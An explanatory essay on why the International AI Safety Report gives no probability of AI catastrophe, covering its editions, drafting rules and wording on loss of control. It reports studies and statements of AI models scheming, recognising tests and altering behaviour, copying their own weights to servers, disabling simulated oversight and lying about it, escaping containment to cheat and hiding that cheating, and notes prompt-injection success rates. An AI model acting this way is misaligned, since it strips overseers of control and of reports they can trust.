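# Why the International AI Safety Report gives no probability of AI catastrophe

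## The report, its authors and the question of likelihood

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring scientific assessment of what the most capable AI systems can do, what harm could come from them and what might reduce it. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the Université de Montréal whose work helped to found modern machine learning. Independent researchers write the text for policymakers, with advice from experts nominated by about thirty governments and a few international bodies. The gravest outcome the report discusses is people permanently losing control of AI systems, which in some scenarios ends in catastrophe. The editions describe how widely experts disagree about how likely this is, but none gives a probability of its own.

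The International AI Safety Report gives governments a careful description of what might happen in an AI catastrophe but doesn't estimate how likely one is, which is unusual for a report about risk. A minister who commissions a study of flood risk will want to know how often the river is likely to flood, as well as how many houses are behind the river wall.

### Origin and publications

The series goes back to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, in the United Kingdom, in November 2023. According to Bengio (2024), in *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, the nations present agreed there, together with the European Union and the United Nations, to support a shared scientific report on advanced AI. The UK Government commissioned the work, as a release from the Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report records, and the secretariat sits in the UK's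 AI Security Institute (until 2025 the AI Safety Institute). Five publications have followed:

- **May 2024:** the interim report, with 75 contributing experts, in time for the AI Seoul Summit.
- **January 2025:** the 2025 report, the first full edition, ahead of the AI Action Summit in Paris. Bengio (2025), in *International AI Safety Report*, gives the number of experts as 96.
- **15 October 2025:** the first key update, a shorter publication on new capabilities and what they imply for risk. The date comes from the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *First key update* (2025).
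- **25 November 2025:** the second key update, on technical safeguards and risk management, dated in the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Second key update* (2025).
- **3 February 2026:** the 2026 report, the second full edition, ahead of the AI Impact Summit in India. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) count over 100 experts.

The headcounts include many people who did not write the text. Of the 75 contributors to the interim report, 16 formed the writing group, 32 were nominated by governments and international bodies, and most of the others were senior advisers. The 2026 report's writing team, of a little over 30 people, is also only part of its headcount. The report lists 29 nominating countries, and the United States, which had a nominee in 2024 and 2025, is not among them.

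The key updates exist because a yearly report kept going out of date. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl gave that reason in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* when the first update came out. The problem arose even before the 2025 report was published. Writing closed on 5 December 2024, and within weeks OpenAI shared test results for a model called o3 that were strong enough for Bengio to add a note at the front, warning readers to treat the risk assessments as already somewhat out of date.

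No third key update seems to have followed the 2026 report. The Australian page for the second update, revised on 1 June 2026, still describes it as the second of two, and searches up to early December 2026 found nothing later. The latest edition therefore relies on evidence published before December 2025.

A preliminary report released on 1 July 2026 is easy to confuse with the series. It comes from the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body that Bengio co-chairs with Maria Ressa, and has a wider remit that includes human rights, culture and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio's statement that science "currently cannot guarantee" that increasingly capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. This statement doesn't specify a level of risk, since it would be true whether the chance of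 catastrophe were one in a million or one in two.

### General-purpose AI and loss of control

The series covers only general-purpose AI, which means AI that can perform a wide variety of tasks. In the interim report, Bengio and the writing group distinguish the model, which is the trained mathematical core (such as GPT-4), from the system, which is the product a company builds around it (such as the ChatGPT app). Either can count as general-purpose. A model that cannot chat but handles many different tasks within structural biology also qualifies. Software with a single skill, such as playing chess, does not. The interim report also leaves autonomous weapons to other forums.

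General-purpose AI is also a much less demanding term than "artificial general intelligence", which usually means a possible future system that equals or surpasses people at all or almost all cognitive tasks. The distinction matters for likelihood because hundreds of millions of people already use general-purpose AI and there are records of its everyday failures, while the catastrophic scenarios mostly concern systems more capable and autonomous than those the writers could examine.

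This difficulty is more central to the 2026 report. Bengio and colleagues narrowed its scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and dropped subjects that the 2025 report had covered, including bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage. Some of the remaining risks, such as AI-assisted cyberattacks, have a growing factual record, but for harms that may come with future capabilities the writers had to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory.

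Loss of control is the main scenario of that sort. In it, AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The definition has shifted slightly since 2024, when Bengio and the writing group described a society that can no longer meaningfully constrain AI systems even once it is clear that they are causing harm. The short 2026 definition puts more weight on recovery, with the phrase "no clear path to regaining control". Both editions treat loss of control as a danger that future systems might pose.

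People could lose control of AI without suffering a catastrophe. The interim report gives the example of computer viruses, which have long spread in large numbers, almost irreversibly, without bringing down the internet. Estimating the probability of catastrophe from loss of control therefore requires at least two numbers: the probability that people lose control, and the probability of catastrophe if they do. Someone who puts the first at 20 percent and the second at 10 percent gets a 2 percent probability of both. If that person reports the 20 percent and a colleague reports the 2 percent, their figures differ by a factor of ten, even though they may agree on every step of the calculation.

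Catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, up to extinction, is broader still. People might use AI to help make biological weapons, which could be catastrophic even if no AI system escaped human control. A "probability of AI catastrophe" is hard to interpret unless readers know which routes to catastrophe it includes and by what date the catastrophe would happen.

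### Two kinds of probability

"Probability" has two different meanings, and much of the argument about the missing figure depends on which one a person has in mind.

A frequency-based probability comes from counting cases. If an insurer has records of 100,000 cars of one model, and 300 of them caught fire within a year, the chance that another such car catches fire next year is about 0.3 percent. The method needs many similar cases and gives nearly the same result whoever does the counting. The 2026 report contains many figures that come from counting. Bengio and colleagues cite platform data in which around 0.07 percent of weekly ChatGPT users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs consistent with an acute mental health crisis. They also report a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software.

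A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person believes something will happen, and a person can give one even when there are no similar cases to count. One traditional way to measure it is with a bet. If someone thinks £10 is a fair price for a ticket that pays £100 if the event happens and nothing otherwise, their probability is 0.1. Two well-informed people can give different probabilities without either having miscounted. The numbers are still not arbitrary, because one can check a forecaster's record over many questions. About seven in ten of the events to which a good forecaster gives 70 percent should happen.

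Humanity has never lost control of a highly capable AI system, so there are no past cases to count, and any probability for that event would be at least partly subjective. It would also be hard to test against experience. Suppose an optimist gives a 1 percent probability to a catastrophe before some date, and a pessimist gives 10 percent. If the date passes without a catastrophe, the optimist had given that outcome 99 percent and the pessimist 90, a ratio of only 1.1 to 1, which is almost no evidence for the optimist's view. If the catastrophe did happen, there might be nobody left to compare the forecasts.

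Bengio and the writing group do make numerical forecasts. In the interim report they project that, if recent trends continue, by the end of 2026 developers will train some models with 40 to 100 times the computing power used for the most compute-intensive models of 2023. Training compute had been growing about fourfold a year, and three years at that rate gives a factor of 64. The interim report also cites work in which Halawi and colleagues found that language models with access to retrieved information could match the combined forecasts of experts on the probability of events. So the group treated event probabilities as a legitimate subject, at least in restricted domains where the answer could later be checked. Loss of control has no measured trend to extend and no set of similar questions whose answers are already known.

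### Why the missing half matters

In the glossary of the interim report, Bengio and the writing group define AI risks as "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm" from developing or deploying AI and the severity of that harm. By this conventional definition, a description of how bad an outcome would be does not state the risk unless it also includes the probability.

The glossary does not fix how to combine the two parts. The simplest rule is to multiply them:

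risk = probability × severity

If the harm is extinction, its severity can be measured, crudely, as the lives of the roughly eight billion people now alive. At a probability of one in ten, the expected loss is 800 million lives. At one in a thousand it is eight million, and at one in ten million it is 800, which is fewer than die on the roads worldwide in a day. Because the severity is the same in all three cases, whether extinction from AI belongs at the top of a government's list or near the bottom depends entirely, under this rule, on the probability, which the editions leave open.

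If the possible harm is large enough, a government may not need an exact probability to justify a cheap precaution, because the precaution is worth taking whether the chance is one in a thousand or one in ten. Some of the experts whose views the interim report summarises reason in roughly this way. They consider loss of control unlikely but still worth attention because it would be so severe. A long halt to the development of the most capable systems, however, would cost a great deal, and whether it is worth that cost could well depend on which estimate is right. A probability would therefore help most with expensive measures, which are also the ones governments are most likely to disagree about.

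Bengio and colleagues explain in the 2026 report that the governments at Bletchley Park initiated it because a clear understanding of the risks would let institutions "act in proportion to their severity and likelihood". To do that, an institution needs at least a rough idea of how likely a risk is, even if it is only a range or an agreed phrase such as "very unlikely".

The editions do describe what would make a bad outcome more likely, which can help readers choose precautions. The interim report has a section on what Bengio and the writing group call cross-cutting risk factors, characteristics that raise the probability or severity of several risks at once. They include AI agents that act with little oversight, and competition that pushes developers to release products before assessing them thoroughly. But a list of risk factors doesn't show how large the probability is. A probability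 that has doubled may have gone from one in a million to two in a million, or from 10 percent to 20 percent.

No one appears to have announced a decision to leave out a probability of AI catastrophe, so readers can only infer the reasons from the drafting rules, the wording of the editions and what contributors have said in their own names.

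## What each edition says about the likelihood of catastrophe

The wording of the editions is the most direct evidence about the choice to give no probability, but little of it concerns likelihood. Each full edition has a chapter on loss of control, with a few sentences on how much experts disagree and a few more on the AI systems of the time. None has a similar passage on catastrophe in general, so any account of how likely the writers thought a catastrophe was has to start with loss of control.

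*International AI Safety Report 2025: First Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) mentions only one finding that may increase the risk of losing control of AI. *International AI Safety Report 2025: Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), published a month later, concentrates on safeguards and does not discuss how likely that loss is.

| Publication | Expert opinion on loss of control | Period | Systems of the day |
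|---|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | Implausible; likely; or "low-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | None | "no significant loss of control risk" |
| 2025 report, January 2025 | Implausible; likely; or "modest-likelihood" but severe enough to consider | "the next several years" in the executive summary and main text, none in the chapter's summary box | Too weak to create "any meaningful risk" |
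| First key update, October 2025 | Nothing | None | Changes in behaviour under testing "potentially" raise the risk |
| Second key update, November 2025 | Nothing | None | Nothing |
| 2026 report, February 2026 | Implausible; or "sufficiently likely" to merit attention | None | "early signs" of relevant capabilities, too weak for loss of control |

### From three groups of experts to two

The interim report says that some experts consider loss of control implausible, some consider it likely, and some see it as one of the "low-likelihood risks that deserve consideration due to their high severity".

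The categories in this sentence don't quite form a scale from low to high probability, because they also reflect whether researchers think the risk deserves a government's attention. Suppose two researchers both put the probability at 2 percent. One thinks that a 2 percent chance of something so speculative is no basis for policy, and calls it implausible. The other thinks that 2 percent is alarming when the outcome could be human extinction, and so belongs in the "low-likelihood" group.

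The 2025 report keeps the three groups but changes "low-likelihood" to "modest-likelihood". It doesn't explain the change or define either term, though most readers would probably take "modest" to be a little higher than "low". Perhaps the writers thought that expert opinion had moved, or perhaps they just found "low" too dismissive, but one adjective is weak evidence for either explanation. The first would need evidence that this particular group of experts had raised its estimates, and the chapter contains none. Its new evidence is about AI systems, which had made what the report calls modest advances in the relevant capabilities.

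Two less obvious changes in the same edition probably matter more. The report now gives a period, "the next several years", though not in the box of key points at the head of the chapter. It also restricts the sentence in the main text to "active" loss of control, in which AI systems behave in ways that undermine human control, and treats separately the "passive" kind, in which people hand over so many decisions to AI systems that they stop meaningfully overseeing them. The interim report had mentioned pressure to delegate decisions as one way people might lose control, without separating the two kinds. So an expert who expected people to drift into dependence on AI by about 2060 could have belonged to the "likely" group in May 2024 and the "implausible" group in January 2025 without changing their mind.

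In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues divide experts into two groups. Some consider loss-of-control scenarios implausible, while others see them as "sufficiently likely that they merit attention due to their high potential severity". Experts who think loss of control is likely no longer have a separate group. Someone who puts the probability at 1 percent and someone who puts it at 80 percent could both belong to the second group, as long as they think the risk merits attention. Dividing experts this way is tidier, but it tells readers less about probability than the first two editions did. Those editions at least reported that some experts thought loss of control would probably happen.

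The main text of the 2026 chapter also describes a different disagreement. It says that some experts find outcomes as extreme as human extinction plausible, while others find such catastrophic outcomes implausible, either because they think AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because they expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour in time. This is the closest that any edition comes to describing opinion on catastrophe itself, but a person can find an outcome plausible and still think it very unlikely. The summary boxes of both full editions use a similarly weak phrase, that some experts "give credence" to human extinction, which would be true of anyone who gave it a probability above zero.

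The interim report then concludes that loss of control is a risk with "uncertain likelihood but potentially extreme severity". The report defines risk as a combination of probability and severity, but here it describes only the severity and calls the probability uncertain.

A busy minister might read only the executive summary. The 2024 and 2025 summaries mention that experts disagree about loss of control. The corresponding paragraph in the 2026 summary mentions neither the disagreement nor extinction. It defines loss of control, states that current systems lack the necessary capabilities, and warns that those capabilities are improving while tests are becoming easier for models to recognise and exploit.

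### Judgements about current systems

In the interim report, Bengio and the writing group are much more definite about the general-purpose AI systems known at the time. They describe "broad agreement" among experts that these systems posed no significant risk of loss of control because their capabilities were too limited. Later in the chapter, they give their own assessment that the risk "appears negligible". This is an informal judgement of likelihood, since nobody would call a one-in-ten chance of permanently losing control of AI negligible.

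The consensus still held in January 2025, and the International AI Safety Report stated it at least as firmly, saying that existing systems were "not capable of undermining human control". But it also described rudimentary versions of some of the abilities that might one day allow AI systems to do so. A research organisation that OpenAI had commissioned to test its model o1 before release reported that o1 had the basic capabilities for simple "scheming", which here means achieving goals by evading human oversight.

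In the first key update, Bengio and colleagues describe a related problem. In experiments, AI models detected that they were being tested and changed their behaviour. Developers can't easily predict what such a model will do once people are using it, and Bengio and colleagues write that this "potentially raises the risk" of someone losing control. They don't estimate the initial risk or how much it might increase. They also warn that most of the evidence came from theoretical models and laboratory experiments, so it was unclear how often such behaviour would occur in ordinary use.

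In the 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues still judge that current systems could not cause loss of control, but they now describe "early signs" of the relevant capabilities. In one laboratory study, researchers gave a model some code and model weights (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) and presented them as its own, and the model copied them to new servers. In the same study, models that researchers had told to reach a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight mechanisms and then made false statements about having done so. But models could not reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computers, and AI agents often lost track of their progress on long tasks. The length of task that agents could complete on their own had been doubling about every seven months since 2019.

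The 2024 and 2025 editions attributed the judgement to a consensus of experts. The 2026 edition no longer does, and towards the end of the chapter it phrases the judgement as the absence of "immediate" loss-of-control risks. The change may only be stylistic, or broad agreement may have become harder to claim, but the chapter offers no evidence either way.

The rest of the chapter also gives some reason to doubt this judgement. The main way to find out that a model lacks a dangerous capability is to test it, and the report says that models now regularly recognise tests and find loopholes in them, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. The judgement may still be right, because models that fail at basic steps of a long task probably can't do them, at least most of the time. But the 2026 statement "not at levels that would enable loss of control" deserves somewhat less confidence than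 the equivalent statement of 2024, even if the wording had been identical.

The judgement is also dated, since it relies on evidence from before December 2025. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, given in his own name on 23 September 2026, Bengio said that in recent months AI agents from leading companies had escaped their individual containment to cheat on tasks and had tried to avoid detection. He also said that uncontrolled agents had autonomously launched coordinated cyberattacks and altered their answers to hide their cheating. By the editions' definition, this would be loss of control only if regaining control had been impossible or extremely costly. Still, the 2026 writers had found it reassuring that systems could not yet combine several of the relevant abilities in the real world, and the agents Bengio described had combined some of them.

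### The conditional judgement of 2025

Only the 2025 report makes its own claim about likelihood for future systems. It argues that active loss of control depends mainly on whether AI systems develop capabilities that would let them undermine human control, and whether some systems would then use those capabilities that way. If AI progress is extremely rapid, the report says, it is impossible to rule out that systems will have the necessary capabilities within the next several years. If progress is slower, it considers their having these capabilities in that time "unlikely".

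This is a substantial claim, and one can see how close it comes to a probability by writing it out (the vertical bar means "given that"):

P(capabilities) = P(extremely rapid) × P(capabilities | extremely rapid) + P(slower) × P(capabilities | slower)

The report describes the capabilities needed for loss of control as unlikely to arrive without extremely rapid progress, and says only that their probability is not zero with it. It gives no probability for extremely rapid progress itself, because experts variously supported slow, rapid and extremely rapid progress. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the capabilities have a 50 percent chance of arriving if progress is extremely rapid and a 2 percent chance if it isn't. Someone who gives extremely rapid progress a 10 percent chance then gets 6.8 percent overall, and someone who gives it a 50 percent chance gets 26 percent. The two results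 differ only because of the forecast about the speed of AI research, on which the report takes no side. Both are probabilities that the capabilities exist. The probability of loss of control would be lower, since a system would also have to use them against human control and succeed.

The chapter doesn't attach a figure to "extremely rapid", which weakens the claim. If the term just means progress fast enough to produce such capabilities within several years, then the reassuring half of the claim is true by definition. That half is informative only if a reader could recognise extremely rapid progress independently, for instance from test scores or from the length of tasks that AI systems complete.

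The results of OpenAI's o3 model cast some doubt on the reassuring half before the report was published. In a note he added about the model, Bengio wrote that the results were evidence that the pace of advances might stay high or even accelerate, and he listed loss of control among the risks they were relevant to. He did not say whether this was the extremely rapid progress the chapter referred to.

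The 2026 chapter has no counterpart to the conditional claim, the one conditional judgement that readers could have based an estimate on. Bengio and colleagues write that it remains uncertain when the relevant capabilities may reach dangerous levels. Elsewhere in the report, they call it plausible that progress to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically, and they cite outside forecasts of capabilities. They also add a third factor to the two from 2025: the environment in which people deploy a system, such as whether it can spend money or reach critical infrastructure. This is a better account of how loss of control might happen, but it gives readers one more unknown to estimate.

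### Biological weapons and cyberattacks

The editions also give no probability of catastrophe from biological weapons or cyberattacks. For these risks, though, they cite tests and incidents and base their wording on that evidence.

The May 2024 edition found "no strong evidence" that current AI systems posed a biological weapons risk. The few available studies didn't clearly show that AI made it easier for malicious people to obtain pathogens than the internet did. The January 2025 edition cited experiments in which an AI system sometimes produced better plans for making biological weapons than human experts with internet access. In response, one AI company had raised its best model's biological risk rating from "low" to "medium".

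By October 2025 the evidence included a study in which language models outperformed 94 percent of experts on a test of troubleshooting virology laboratory procedures. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems "could soon" help people develop biological weapons, though they called the evidence limited and contested. They also reported that the AI company Anthropic had released a model with stronger protections because it could not determine whether the model had crossed the company's danger threshold. The 2026 report describes several developers as being in this position.

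"Could not rule out" means that a company tried to show that something was safe and did not succeed. That could happen whether the chance of harm was 1 percent or 50 percent, so the phrase does not imply high risk, though it is easy to misread that way. It is still more useful than a report of disagreement, because a reader knows who made the judgement, about which model and after what kind of test.

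The assessment of cyberattacks changed the most between editions. The interim report found no substantial evidence that general-purpose AI could automate sophisticated cybersecurity tasks. The January 2025 report said that AI systems could do cybersecurity tasks of low and medium complexity, and that state-sponsored groups were exploring their use. The February 2026 report said that criminals and state-associated attackers were actively using AI in their operations. The main remaining uncertainty was whether attackers or defenders would benefit more.

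The only numerical likelihood in this material comes from an outside source. In the first key update, Bengio and colleagues cite a prediction by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, a government agency, that by 2027 AI will "almost certainly (95-100% confidence)" make cyber offence more effective and efficient. The predicted change is mild, and its near-certainty is compatible with almost any probability of a catastrophic attack.

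In the second key update, Bengio and colleagues also report that attackers who hide malicious instructions in the material a model reads get past its safeguards about half the time when they have ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, each would have a roughly 7 percent chance of success. The success rate over ten attempts could be measured because researchers can repeat the attack thousands of times. The update adds that AI companies lack clear methods for defining an acceptable level of risk, so even a good estimate of harm could not be compared with an agreed limit.

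### How many experts, by when, and how likely is "likely"

No edition gives the number of experts in any of its groups. The three-group sentence would be true whether 95 experts in 100 thought loss of control implausible or 95 in 100 thought it likely. Even without a survey, a report can indicate roughly how common a view is. In the interim report's chapter on jobs, Bengio and the writing group write that "many economists" expect new jobs to offset the losses, and that economists consider scenarios of a dramatic collapse in demand for labour "relatively fringe". The nearest equivalent in the chapter on loss of control is that "a subset of researchers" think the risk deserves consideration, which could mean almost any number of them.

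It is also unclear who the experts are. In the first two full texts, the sentence describing three groups of experts names nobody and cites no references. The contributors say in both texts that they continue to disagree about AI risks, so the groups might describe the contributors, the wider field or both. In the 2026 text, Bengio and colleagues cite six references for the view that human extinction is plausible and four for the view that catastrophic outcomes are implausible. Readers can use these to look up some of the people who hold each view, but not to tell how common each view is.

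Both early texts mention a statement, signed by several hundred researchers, that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. In 2024, Bengio and the writing group point out that the statement does not explicitly refer to loss of control. In 2025, Bengio and the other writers count loss of control among the concerns behind it, and note that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it. Neither account helps much with probability, because a person could sign the statement whether they thought the chance of extinction was 1 percent or 50 percent.

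The missing time period matters because the same yearly risk gives very different totals over different periods. If the chance of losing control were 1 percent each year, given that it had not already happened, the total would be about 5 percent over five years and about 53 percent over the 75 years from 2025 to 2100. The same expert could then consistently call loss of control a low-likelihood risk over the next several years and a likely event this century. The 2025 report says in its key findings that some experts think a set of risks, including loss of control, is decades away, while others think societal-scale harm could come within a few years. It doesn't say which of the three groups holds which view, so some of the apparent disagreement about probability could be disagreement about dates, or about which dates the question covers.

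In ordinary English, "likely" usually means more probable than not, so a reader would naturally take the "likely" group of 2024 and 2025 to have put loss of control above 50 percent. The "sufficiently likely" of 2026 doesn't imply that, since a probability of 1 percent might well be sufficient for an outcome as bad as extinction. Bengio and colleagues also use "likely" in their own forecast that general-purpose AI "will likely automate a wide range of cognitive tasks", again without giving a probability range. "Low" and "modest" are no better defined. One reader could take "modest-likelihood" to mean 2 percent and another 20 percent, and neither could tell from the chapter which of them was right.

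## How drafting rules and governments shaped the wording

Under the rules for the 2024 and 2025 publications, governments nominated experts who could comment on drafts and put a disagreement on record, but neither the governments nor their nominees could block a sentence. Bengio, as Chair, had the final say on the wording. These rules don't support the common explanation that the probability is missing because some thirty governments had to agree on the text and could never have agreed on a number.

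The drafting rules are in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), a list of 33 short paragraphs headed "principles and procedures" and dated 1 February 2024. In its press release, the government said they were inspired by best practice at bodies such as the IPCC, the UN's climate panel. They don't include the IPCC's best-known practice, in which governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line.

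### Who drafts, who comments and who decides

On paper, an edition goes through five steps:

1. Under paragraphs 17 to 19, the Chair sets the scope and appoints the writing group and the senior advisers.
2. The writing group drafts the text, which paragraph 2 defines as a synthesis of the scientific literature.
3. Under paragraphs 22 to 24, the Expert Advisory Panel meets at least twice, with the Chair presiding, and gives feedback on drafts.
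4. Under paragraph 28, the secretariat, which is part of the UK government, collects the panel's comments and coordinates the edits.
5. Under paragraphs 31 to 33, the Chair settles whatever is still in dispute, and panel members who disagree may have their views noted in the report.

Paragraph 17, the most relevant to the missing probability, gives the Chair, Bengio, "final decision-making authority" over the content of the report, "including wording in the final version". Nobody on the panel had the formal power to stop him from including a probability of catastrophe. In his foreword to the interim report, he wrote that it was important to him that the UK government had agreed to "complete independence" for the scientists writing it.

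The editions describe this authority a little differently. According to both the interim report and the 2025 report, the independent experts writing the text, led by the Chair, "collectively had full discretion over its content". Governments have no vote under either description, but the difference could affect whether a report gives a probability. A Chair who decides alone can settle on a figure himself, but if he prefers to decide with his writers, he has to get 16 people to agree on one, or more than 30 for the 2026 report.

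The rules make consensus a goal. Under paragraph 31, the Chair and the secretariat "will work to reach consensus" among panel members. If the meetings don't produce consensus, the Chair decides under paragraph 32. Members then see a near-final version, and under paragraph 33, those who still object can have their views printed in footnotes or an appendix. So a single government could have its objection printed, but it could not hold up publication.

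The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's later *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI* would give governments real control over the wording of the panel's annual report. To "encourage political buy-in", it suggests an advisory council that could amend the report's language, with a two-thirds majority for each change. Twenty governments on a council of thirty could then delete a probability, which even all thirty could not have done under the 2024 rules for Bengio's report.

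The procedures formally covered only the first two publications. Paragraph 15 limits the parts on organisation and disputes to those two, and paragraph 14 provides for a review before any further report. No revised version seems to have appeared. When the UK government updated its web page on Bengio's report in July 2025, it changed the list of panel members but left the 2024 rules in place.

For the 2026 edition, the evidence of Bengio's authority therefore comes from the report and from people who worked on it. Stephen Clare, one of its two lead writers, and Stephen Casper, who led the section on technical safeguards, described the process on a podcast of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank in Washington. According to the transcript in StationLM's *Inside The Second International AI Safety Report* (2026), Clare said that the UK secretariat was responsible only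 for delivering the report, that Bengio's research institute, Mila, employed the writers on contract, and that the writing team and "ultimately" Bengio decided the content.

### Whether the rules left room for a number

Paragraph 8 is the rule that deals most directly with disagreement. Under it, reports should "clearly state where expert consensus exists", explain which points experts in the field still dispute and for what reasons, and describe both sides fairly. A table of experts' estimates would be a better way to acknowledge where experts disagree than the report's published wording.

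Suppose that ten experts each estimate the probability of losing control of AI by 2050. Seven say 1 percent, one says 10, one says 40 and one says 80. A table of these estimates would show that most of the group consider the outcome very unlikely and a small minority consider it at least quite likely, which readers couldn't learn from the sentence "experts disagree". The table would not explain why the ten disagree, but the writers could have done that in prose, as they did anyway. The interim report attributes much of the disagreement to different expectations about how fast AI will advance, what steps society will take to limit the risks, and how well those steps will work.

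The other principles would have allowed such a table too. Paragraph 9 allows sources without peer review if they are of high quality, and under paragraph 10, writers should acknowledge the limits of the evidence they cite. The report could therefore have included a survey with a low response rate or a vague question, as long as it noted the flaw. It is harder to judge whether the rules would have allowed other ways of printing a number. All these judgments are inferences from the rules, since nobody seems to have asked the Chair publicly.

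| Form of the number | Paragraphs that bear on it | Compatible with the rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Estimates that experts have already published, side by side | 2, 8, 9, 10 | Yes |
| A new poll of the report's own contributors | 2, 8 | Probably, though it would be new research in a synthesis of existing research |
| One joint estimate by the writing group | 2, 11, 17 | Probably, if the Chair approved it |
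| Separate estimates with and without strict regulation | 11 | Doubtful |

The doubt in the last row comes from paragraph 11, under which reports "will be neutral on policy issues" and make no policy recommendations. Giving a probability is not itself a policy recommendation. One government might want to act on any chance of catastrophe above one in a thousand, and another only on a chance above one in twenty. If both accept the scientists' estimate of one in a hundred, only the first will act, but the scientists have not taken a side.

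But policy is harder to keep out of the calculation itself. If the chance of catastrophe depends on what governments do, an overall probability has to include a forecast of what they will do:

P(catastrophe) = P(strict rules) × P(catastrophe | strict rules) + P(no strict rules) × P(catastrophe | no strict rules)

Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 1 percent with strict rules and 10 percent without them. Someone who thinks strict rules are 90 percent likely gets an overall probability of 1.9 percent, while someone who thinks they are 10 percent likely gets 9.1 percent. Their estimates differ only because they disagree about politics. The interim report excludes that subject from its scope, stating that it does not discuss how regulation might affect the speed of development.

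The International AI Safety Report could have avoided predicting what governments would do by giving separate probabilities of catastrophe with and without strict rules. But almost anyone would read "10 percent without strict rules, 1 percent with them" as an argument for strict rules, even if the report added that the choice was up to governments. The requirement to stay neutral on policy, rather than the need for consensus, is therefore the best reason to think that the drafting rules discouraged a number, though this is still an inference. This argument applies only to the report's own estimates, because reporting other people's published figures is no more a policy position than reporting that people disagree.

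Bengio and the writing group give a different explanation in the introduction to the interim report. They say they often held back from "confident views" because scientists had not yet reached a consensus on the risks. They describe what scientists currently know and disagree about, and leave policymakers to judge how cautious to be about risks that "remain ambiguous".

That standard is stricter than the one in paragraph 8, which asks writers to describe disagreements but does not tell them to withhold their own view when experts disagree. The writers seem to have adopted the stricter standard as a custom. It fits their treatment of loss of control in 2024, when they were firm about the systems of the day but only described the debate about future ones. They did not always follow it, since in 2025 they made a conditional judgement about future capabilities. The custom would explain why they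 gave no figure of their own, but not why they didn't list other people's figures.

### Pressure that remained without a veto

Bengio had the final say, but he may have had good reasons not to use it. Under the rules, he was supposed to seek consensus before overruling anyone, and every member he overruled could object in print. The report was meant to give governments a shared basis for discussion, and it would have lost some of its value if a dozen nominees had used an appendix to disown a sentence.

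Trying to avoid objections from a large panel could favour vague wording. The panel for the interim report had 32 members. If each had a 10 percent chance of objecting to a particular number, independently of the others, the chance that nobody objected would be 0.9 to the power of 32, or about 3 percent. If a vaguer sentence lowered each member's chance of objecting to 2 percent, the chance of no objections would rise to about 52 percent. Real panel members influence each other, so the true figures would differ, but a Chair who wanted to avoid objections would have a strong reason to prefer the vaguer sentence.

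Besides checking facts, members of Bengio's panel were expected to "share and promote the findings of the report in their own countries", according to a notice listing the members, as updated on 4 July 2025. Some were professors, and others worked for ministries. An official who has to present the findings at home might be much more comfortable with "experts disagree" than with "5 percent", because a journalist would then ask what the government intended to do about the 5 percent.

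The UK government could also have influenced the wording through the secretariat. Under paragraph 30, the secretariat must advise the Chair on making the report "suitable for a policy audience". This could mean using shorter sentences and fewer technical terms, or removing things that ministers would find difficult. There is no evidence that anyone used this role to change a statement about likelihood, and Clare's account, in which the secretariat only handled delivery, suggests that no one did.

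The interim report was also written quickly. It was completed about six months after the Bletchley Park summit, and Bengio described it as an "extremely rapid collaboration". Agreeing on a probability would have required agreeing on a definition of catastrophe, a date and a method for combining opinions, and the panel was required to meet only twice. The 2025 edition had a few more months and the 2026 edition a full year, so lack of time explains the missing probability less well with each edition.

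Casper gives the most specific account of how writers treated comments. He said that the people who designed the process deliberately did not require writers to accept feedback from governments or industry. In one case, a prominent AI organisation was unhappy with a paragraph in the capabilities chapter and failed to get it changed. He also said, in an unclear sentence, that writers did have to accept feedback from some of the report's formal chairs, members and advisers. He may have meant only Bengio, the lead writers and the senior advisers. If he also meant the Expert Advisory Panel, government nominees had more influence in practice than governments themselves. The 2026 report says that the writers consider all feedback and incorporate it "where appropriate".

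Some of the pressure for agreement came from the project's purpose. Clare recalled that the governments at Bletchley Park had heard views ranging from "very hyped-up" to "very Doom-focused", with little agreement about what the technology could do. They wanted a shared evidence base. Writers who accept that task will naturally work hardest on sentences that both camps can use, even if no official asks them to. This pressure leaves no trace in comments or footnotes, so it is hard to confirm or rule out.

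### The one named dissent

Ciarán Seoighe, the Irish nominee, was the only dissenter named through the procedure for recording objections. He was then at Science Foundation Ireland, the country's science funding agency. He wrote both of the notes on a page headed "Differing views" at the back of the interim report.

In his first note, Seoighe objected that the report's general tone was "excessively negative". He accepted that the report describes the future of AI as open, but he was concerned that its language could give the impression that humanity's outlook was bleak "no matter what steps are taken", and that this could weaken its effect on policymakers. In his second note, he asked for future editions to cover the effects of generative AI on education, the information ecosystem and democratic processes, as well as regulatory approaches and human rights assessments, whose absence he called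 a significant omission.

Neither note mentions a probability, so Seoighe's dissent isn't evidence that governments opposed one. A number might even have helped with his first complaint. If the report had estimated a 10 percent chance of catastrophe without further precautions and a 1 percent chance with them, readers would have had little reason to conclude that precautions were useless. Vague warnings about extreme outcomes are more likely to leave that impression, because they don't show how much a precaution would reduce the risk.

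Seoighe was not hostile to the project either. Before the interim report came out, he told Ireland's Business Post that the report would be crucial to avoiding a late scramble to regulate AI (*UK-led AI risk report will avoid 'late scramble' on safety*). He seems to have wanted policymakers to act and worried that gloomy language would put them off.

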